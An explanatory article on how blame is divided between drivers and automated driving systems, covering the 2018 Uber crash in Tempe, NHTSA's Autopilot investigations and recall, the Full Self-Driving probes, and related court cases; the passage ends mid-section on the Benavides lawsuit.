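# Who is blamed when a self-driving or driver-assist car crashes: the driver or the system

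## Levels of automation and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

When a car that steers and brakes itself crashes, the blame can fall on the person who was supposed to supervise it, on the company that made the system, or on both. This depends largely on how much of the driving the system was doing. American regulators use a scale of six levels, 0 to 5, from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, a driver assistance system (ADAS) steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road at all times. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. At Levels 3 to 5, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

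Several American institutions may examine the same crash for different purposes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why it happened and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or punish. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates whether the vehicle is defective, as it later did with Autopilot, and oversees recalls. Prosecutors consider whether somebody committed a crime, and they have charged Tesla owners as well as a professional test driver. Civil juries decide who pays damages. Because these questions are separate, a driver can be guilty of a crime even if the car is also defective.

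On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental automated driving system (ADS). Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

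The car is hard to place on the SAE scale. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest account of the crash, describes the car as Level 4 by intent, meaning the finished system would need no human on its mapped routes. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, calls it Level 3. For blame, the driver's duties matter more than the label. The software was unfinished, and Uber required Vasquez to monitor it constantly, as the driver of a Level 2 system must.

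### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. That left ample time to stop, but the way the software predicted movement was flawed. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that kind of object and the object's previously tracked positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions. An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane.

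The NTSB published the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
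| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily from left to right as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly before the 1.2-second mark for a planned right turn, not in response to her.

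At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than a set rate. Uber had programmed the car to hold back from braking for one second in such emergencies, a pause called action suppression, while the software checked that the hazard was real and the safety driver had a chance to intervene. The car did not alert the driver during the pause. Afterwards, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking to the limit would not have prevented this one, so the car sounded a tone and started a plan to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

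Uber included the pause because experimental software detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes violently for each one is dangerous. The company's crash history gives this reasoning some support. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but objected to combining it with a design that would not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

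How much did the lost second matter? The recorded speeds allow a rough answer (the calculation is the author's own). Between the 1.2-second mark and the impact the car covered about 22.3 metres. Its speed at the start was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance it needed a steady deceleration of

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

That is above the software's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police measured for the car on that road. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would therefore have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, ignoring the time brakes take to build up. This margin is too small to rely on, because the NTSB also puts the car about 243 feet from the impact point at 3.9 seconds. That would leave only about 20.5 metres at 1.2 seconds and raise the required deceleration to about 9.1 m/s². On either figure, full braking would have removed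 most of the car's speed.

### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and kept looking down for five. She looked up with about one second left, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision, and braked after it. A camera facing into the cabin recorded the whole trip, and the NTSB found that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road during her previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from the streaming service Hulu show that her personal phone was playing the television programme *The Voice* from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

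The safety driver could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, at the edge of the roadway, and a colleague driving the crash car saw the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB's analysis found nothing blocking the driver's line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact onward. Tempe's police chief had told a newspaper that the collision would have been hard to avoid in any mode, because Herzberg came out of the shadows. The dashcam footage seemed to support this, but investigators who stood at the site at night found it much brighter than it looked in the video.

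The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. By that estimate, the driver had to start braking at least about two seconds before impact, earlier than the calculation above implies. Investigators seem to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time remaining, although a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking. If so, their estimate favored Vasquez by understating the time she had to react, but it still counted against her. Police calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg and called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature based partly on interviews with Vasquez.

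The operator's account changed. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events to Uber. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers later said she was reading an Uber staff messaging program on the work phone, which rested on her right knee, while the show played on the other phone on the passenger seat. In every version she was not watching the road, but there is some room for argument about what she was watching, because the Hulu record proves only that the show was running and the cabin camera did not capture the phone in the console.

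The NTSB went on to ask why. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. Vasquez had driven this loop in autonomous mode 73 times. Wired recounts that Google had the same problem in 2013, when it lent self-driving prototypes to employees for their commutes. The employees were told to watch the road, but they typed on their phones and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks. An Uber operator in Pittsburgh, Adam Caplinger, reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. Managers then showed him a video in which he was still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing.

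### Uber's choices

Uber's design relied on the safety driver's attention as the last protection against a collision, and the company had removed other protections. The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers had the car switch it off whenever their own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

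Volvo later tested what its braking would have done in 20 simulations that varied how Herzberg moved. In 17 the car avoided her, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply. The obstacle to using Volvo's braking had been real, but the companies removed it in only nine months. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed priorities with Volvo and left the factory braking on.

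Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. When Vasquez started training, one operator watched the road and the other logged events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more cars; it told Wired that cost was not a factor. The second operator had also been an extra lookout and a witness. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, used two operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put the second operator back.

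That left managers in the office to supervise the operators. Uber banned phone use, covered the ban in training and put up a poster about it in the Tempe garage. Managers could check compliance by reviewing cabin videos, but they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

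In Uber's favour, it gave operators at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. But this also shows that the company expected jaywalkers and left the operator to handle them. Streetsblog reported that Uber officials later acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' task was. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg went further and applied the term "automation complacency" to the company itself, which he believed had dropped the second person because everything was going so well.

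### Probable cause

The NTSB presented its findings in a fixed form, with one probable cause followed by contributing factors. The probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB then listed three failings by Uber: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators", and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The last contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

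By regulation, the NTSB's findings do not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But the order in which the agency lists causes still matters, because people outside the agency read it as a ranking. In its account of the 2023 court hearing, Newsday reported that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, and immediately afterward that the NTSB had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause".

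The evidence allowed a different order. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's simulation indicated that the braking system Uber had switched off would have too. Vasquez's failure differs in that it came last and breached a duty that only she had. But the NTSB also concluded that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction, which is as good a reason to put the company first. The human-factors website Visual Expert argues that the board's conclusion contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. "Contradicts" is too strong, since a lapse can be both predictable and decisive, but the objection does weaken the case for the ranking.

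By contrast, the NTSB's six recommendations are addressed to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber, and none is aimed at safety drivers. They ask for safety plans, reviews of those plans and a safety management system at Uber. They are only requests. In its covering letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2019) wrote that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days".

### The prosecution

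Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the question of Uber's liability to Yavapai County because of a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai office wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). It recommended further expert work on what Vasquez "would or should have seen", and did not rule out charges against individual managers or employees. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor specialising in automated driving, warned that the decision "doesn't exonerate Uber" and might be of little guidance in future cases. The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

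A technical program manager at Uber had made a similar case against the company to the police. According to court documents that Wired cites, the manager called the lead detective to say that Vasquez was going to take too much of the blame, and that Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

In September 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), street safety advocates objected that only she was charged, and thought that her employer and the designers of the car and the road should be held accountable too.

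Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, so the case never went to trial. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) calls this a reduced charge. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. At the hearing, Newsday reported, her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame, and that once it had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was not a matter of "if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The county attorney said the sentence reflected mitigating and aggravating factors.

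No jury weighed Uber's share of the blame either. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of her death, and later with her parents and son. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the early settlement spared Uber a possible court precedent on liability for autonomous cars. NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving systems that it could use to judge the software. Uber broke no federal rule by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because no rule required a car to have it.

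### A moral crumple zone?

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone gives way to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the technology and its maker.

Vasquez had little control over the software, but she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear view, and Uber paid her to use them. She knew the rule about phones. The show was playing before the car reached the public road, so boredom on that night's drive cannot explain why she started it. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" but described her longest downward look as deliberate. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph at the wheel, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers when Wired asked him about it.

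But if the distraction was typical, Uber should have expected it. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe, many of them driving the same loops alone at night, and a ban that managers seldom enforced could not keep all of them attentive. Uber checked so little that the 18 violations it found are a poor guide to the total. Vasquez had no say in how many people sat in the car, whether the Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, or whether the software sounded an alert 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2. Each of those decisions made safety depend more on her attention without helping her stay attentive.

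The term therefore fits the legal outcome better than it fits her part in the crash. She was at fault, but she was the only one held criminally responsible for a death that the NTSB also traced to her employer and the state. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. A year after the crash, with criminal charges against the company ruled out, Uber's self-driving unit raised a billion dollars from investors.

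## The federal investigations of Tesla's Autopilot and the recall

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise Autopilot, whereas Uber paid and trained the people who watched its test cars. In May 2016 a Tesla customer, Joshua Brown, died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. Autopilot was on, and neither he nor the car braked. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its reconstruction indicated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, suggesting that Brown had not been paying attention for a long time. Seven years later the agency used the same kind of measurement as evidence against Autopilot's design.

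The NTSB considered Autopilot's design sooner. In March 2018, five days after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the barrier where two roadways divide. The crash killed its driver, Walter Huang, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. In describing the probable cause, the NTSB's 2020 report first listed Autopilot steering the car off course because of the system's limitations. It then listed Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

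In the Tempe case, the board had named only the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The Mountain View report may list Autopilot first because Autopilot steered towards the barrier before Huang failed to correct it. But the software also went wrong first in Tempe, and a distracted person then failed to step in. The clearest difference between the cases is that Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road, while Huang was a customer.

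After a Model 3 drove under another crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB blamed the driver, Tesla and the regulator, NHTSA, according to Krisher (2022) in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*. The board had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to roads where it worked safely and that NHTSA require better checks on drivers' attention. By June 2022 NHTSA had not acted on either recommendation.

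### Crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened its main investigation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. Since January 2018, Teslas had run into vehicles at emergency scenes 11 times, injuring 17 people and killing one. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) reports that most of these crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Autopilot or its cruise control was on as each car approached. The agency still gave the driver "primary responsibility" for spotting obstacles, but it planned to examine how Tesla monitored and enforced the driver's attention.

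In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation had grown to cover 16 crashes. In those with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those nine gave none at all during that last use of Autopilot. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash, too late for a driver to do much.

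Tesla's system checked whether drivers were paying attention by detecting their hands on the wheel. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had commented on the Uber case, told Krisher that a person can easily keep a hand on the wheel while paying no attention to the road. General Motors' Super Cruise uses an infrared camera to watch the driver's eyes, but Smith thought drivers could zone out with that system too.

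NHTSA also said that a driver's misuse of a vehicle "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Misuse is foreseeable if the maker could have expected it and designed against it. The rest of the case depended on this principle, which matters more for a Level 2 system than for most products because the system is only safe if a person supervises it. How well the system works therefore depends partly on how people actually behave when they supervise it.

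NHTSA said at the time that "all state laws hold the human driver responsible for operation of their vehicles". The car could still be defective, because the legal test for a defect is whether the car creates an unreasonable risk given what drivers are likely to do.

### How 956 crashes became 467

By the time it closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It studied 446 of them in detail, using video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, reported between August 2022 and August 2023, it relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video and logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown:

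| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept in the analysis** | **467** | **13** |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unintentionally overrode the steering | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
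| FSD Beta, a test version of FSD, in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The figure of 956 is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. Even the 467 are only crashes that fitted a pattern, and in many of them the driver could have prevented the collision. But the exclusion of the other 489 does not clear Tesla's systems in all of them. Crashes with too little data might have belonged in any category, and NHTSA set the FSD Beta crashes aside because they involved a different product. These exclusions are one reason the agency wrote of "at least" 13 fatal crashes.

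The steering-override crashes show most clearly how a driver's mistake and a design choice can combine. In Autopilot, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control manages speed and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. If the driver did not notice, the car kept going at a steady speed with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The agency blamed the drivers' disengagement "coupled with the Autopilot system design".

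The drivers on slippery roads were using Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it, and Tesla could fairly point to its instructions. NHTSA answered that the car let them use it there anyway.

### What the drivers could have seen

All 13 deadly crashes that NHTSA kept were frontal collisions, so the agency looked hardest at these. In 109 of the 143 that it studied in detail, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

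| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, then, the driver had at least five seconds. A rough calculation, not taken from NHTSA, shows what that means. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². To stop in time, the driver must be able to see the obstacle for at least

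t = 1.5 + v / 2a = 1.5 + 31.3 / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.7 seconds.

Five seconds would therefore have been enough to avoid the obstacle on a dry road, and so would the upper part of the two-to-five-second range. With two seconds, the same driver would hit it at about 62 mph.

Few of the drivers used the time they had to react. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish how the driver responded, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

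These figures support Tesla's argument that the driver is to blame. ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* reports Tesla's position that it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive by itself and they must be ready to take over at all times. Drivers who followed this instruction would have avoided many of these crashes. Tesla also argued in court that the driver alone was to blame for a 2019 death in Florida, but Stempel's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury assigned the company a third of the responsibility.

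NHTSA used the same figures as evidence against Autopilot's design, noting that the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". If a driver can miss a visible hazard for ten seconds and still pass the attention check, the check does not measure whether anyone is supervising the car. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path, much as Brown's car had done in Williston. NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time, but now it counted the crash as evidence that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive.

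The evidence establishes that Tesla's checks failed to catch inattention in many serious crashes that an attentive driver could have prevented. NHTSA mostly inferred that inattention from the drivers' failure to react, and the visibility figures do not show where they were looking. A collection of crashes leaves out every driver who looked up and braked, so it cannot show how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, or whether they crash more than people who drive without it. NHTSA did not base its finding on a crash rate, partly because of gaps in Tesla's crash telemetry.

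### Other makers and the name "Autopilot"

NHTSA compared Tesla's design with its competitors' by requesting information from twelve other manufacturers and testing some of their systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. The agency also objected that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and that Autosteer switched off if they persisted. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, paused their lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Krisher added that other carmakers restricted their systems to limited-access divided highways.

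The comparison strengthens the case that the misuse was foreseeable, because other companies had found ways to keep the driver more involved. It does not prove that their customers crash less often. Most of those companies learned of crashes mainly when customers filed claims, so NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts.

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot". It said the name suggests that the driver is not in control and "may lead drivers to believe" that the system can do more than it can. It contrasted this with competitors' use of words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". In the name's defence, an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot in charge, but pilots train to use it, and a car buyer may know the word only from films. NHTSA's published analysis did not measure how many drivers the name had misled, so this is the least well supported of its criticisms.

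California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The state had to show only that the advertising was misleading, not that the names had caused any crash. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's decision against the company and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026, after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

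### Recall 23V-838

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, including every Tesla model sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. According to the recall filing, which Teslarati quotes, the update made visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. It added checks when drivers engaged Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would lose access to Autosteer.

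Tesla wrote in its recall filing that how noticeable Autopilot's controls were, and how much they covered, "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By writing "may be", Tesla stopped short of admitting a failure, and by writing "misuse", it kept the blame on the driver. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla said in the filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add the warnings.

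In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings "were insufficient" in certain circumstances. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA described its analysis as aligned with Tesla's conclusion, which makes the two sound closer than they were. Still, Tesla had filed a safety recall on the ground that its controls might not prevent misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the view that misuse is solely the driver's problem.

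By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened a follow-up, RQ24-009, to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results from the agency's first tests. In one comparison, made with the car's camera obscured, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

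No update would prevent every crash, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not by themselves show that a remedy has failed. A stronger objection is that, as Tesla told NHTSA, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse that choice. The drivers most likely to turn off an attention check are those who find it annoying, and they may need it most. This weakens the argument Tesla could make that a driver who turns off a safeguard accepts the risk. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by December 2026.

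### Full Self-Driving

The later investigations concern FSD, which also responds to traffic lights and makes turns on city streets. Tesla's argument is harder to defend here, because in some of these cases even an attentive driver might have had too little time or information to step in.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars over 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Fourteen reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA states that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but asks whether sudden manoeuvres by FSD leave any chance to supervise it. Some cars reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection, which a driver who has watched the car stop correctly has little reason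 to expect. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, so part of the count may reflect a local fault. The total still rose to 80 within about two months, according to EVMagz. CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations* reported that Tesla told NHTSA overlapping investigations were straining its ability to respond, and obtained an extension until February 2026 to answer the agency's questions.

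In the other investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects when its cameras have poor visibility. Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, and added software to detect when glare, dust or fog degraded their view. NHTSA suspects that this software misses such conditions or warns the driver too late. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

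Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Drivers can also see glare or fog and should take extra care in it, but they cannot tell what the cameras have missed unless the car shows them.

NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026 that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements, most of them posts on X by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk. When a user asked whether they could text while using FSD, Musk had replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He had also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel while FSD drove. NHTSA asked whether such statements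 implied more automation than the system provides, and requested a list of every form of misuse Tesla had considered during development.

These posts weaken Tesla's defence that it always tells drivers to stay ready. They also make misuse easier to foresee, because the company was advertising some of it. But the letter does not show that any driver in the nine crashes had seen the posts. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis typically precedes a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed either FSD investigation by December 2026.

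NHTSA has not always found against Tesla. In July 2026 it closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers' accounts can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, the driver told police that an automated driving assistance system was engaged, but Tesla's head of self-driving said the driver had overridden it by flooring the accelerator. Federal investigators reported the following month that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down, which suggests that the software was not at fault, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't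 to blame in crash* (2026).

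## Lawsuits and prosecutions over Autopilot crashes

Tesla has argued in court, as it has to regulators, that the driver is always responsible for the car. Until 2025 it had not lost a jury trial over an Autopilot crash.

Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023. Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a curb in Los Angeles while on Autopilot and the airbag injured her face. Tesla said its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets, and the jury awarded her nothing. In the other case, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on, so the verdict is weak evidence of how jurors divide blame between a driver and the system.

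Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family over the Mountain View crash in April 2024, just before trial, so no jury considered the case. The NTSB had listed Autopilot's steering first among the causes of the crash.

Prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad after his Model S, driving on Autopilot, exited a freeway in Gardena, California, in December 2019, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. Because of his plea, as with Rafaela Vasquez's in 2023, no jury considered how far the automation had contributed.

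### The crash in Key Largo

A federal jury in Miami heard Tesla's defence in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025. The parties agreed on most of the facts, which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out in her pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control would not go above 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

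McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. But he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. He testified that he "trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

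Tesla logged how McGee used Autopilot but did not significantly restrict his use of it. If drivers ignored several warnings to hold the wheel, the car locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and restarting Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already struck out once and was one warning chime away from a second strikeout.

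### Was the car defective?

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The jury must consider the state of the art when the car was made, not when the case is tried.

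The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides' family, named three features that they thought the car should have had. In the motion it filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) answered each point:

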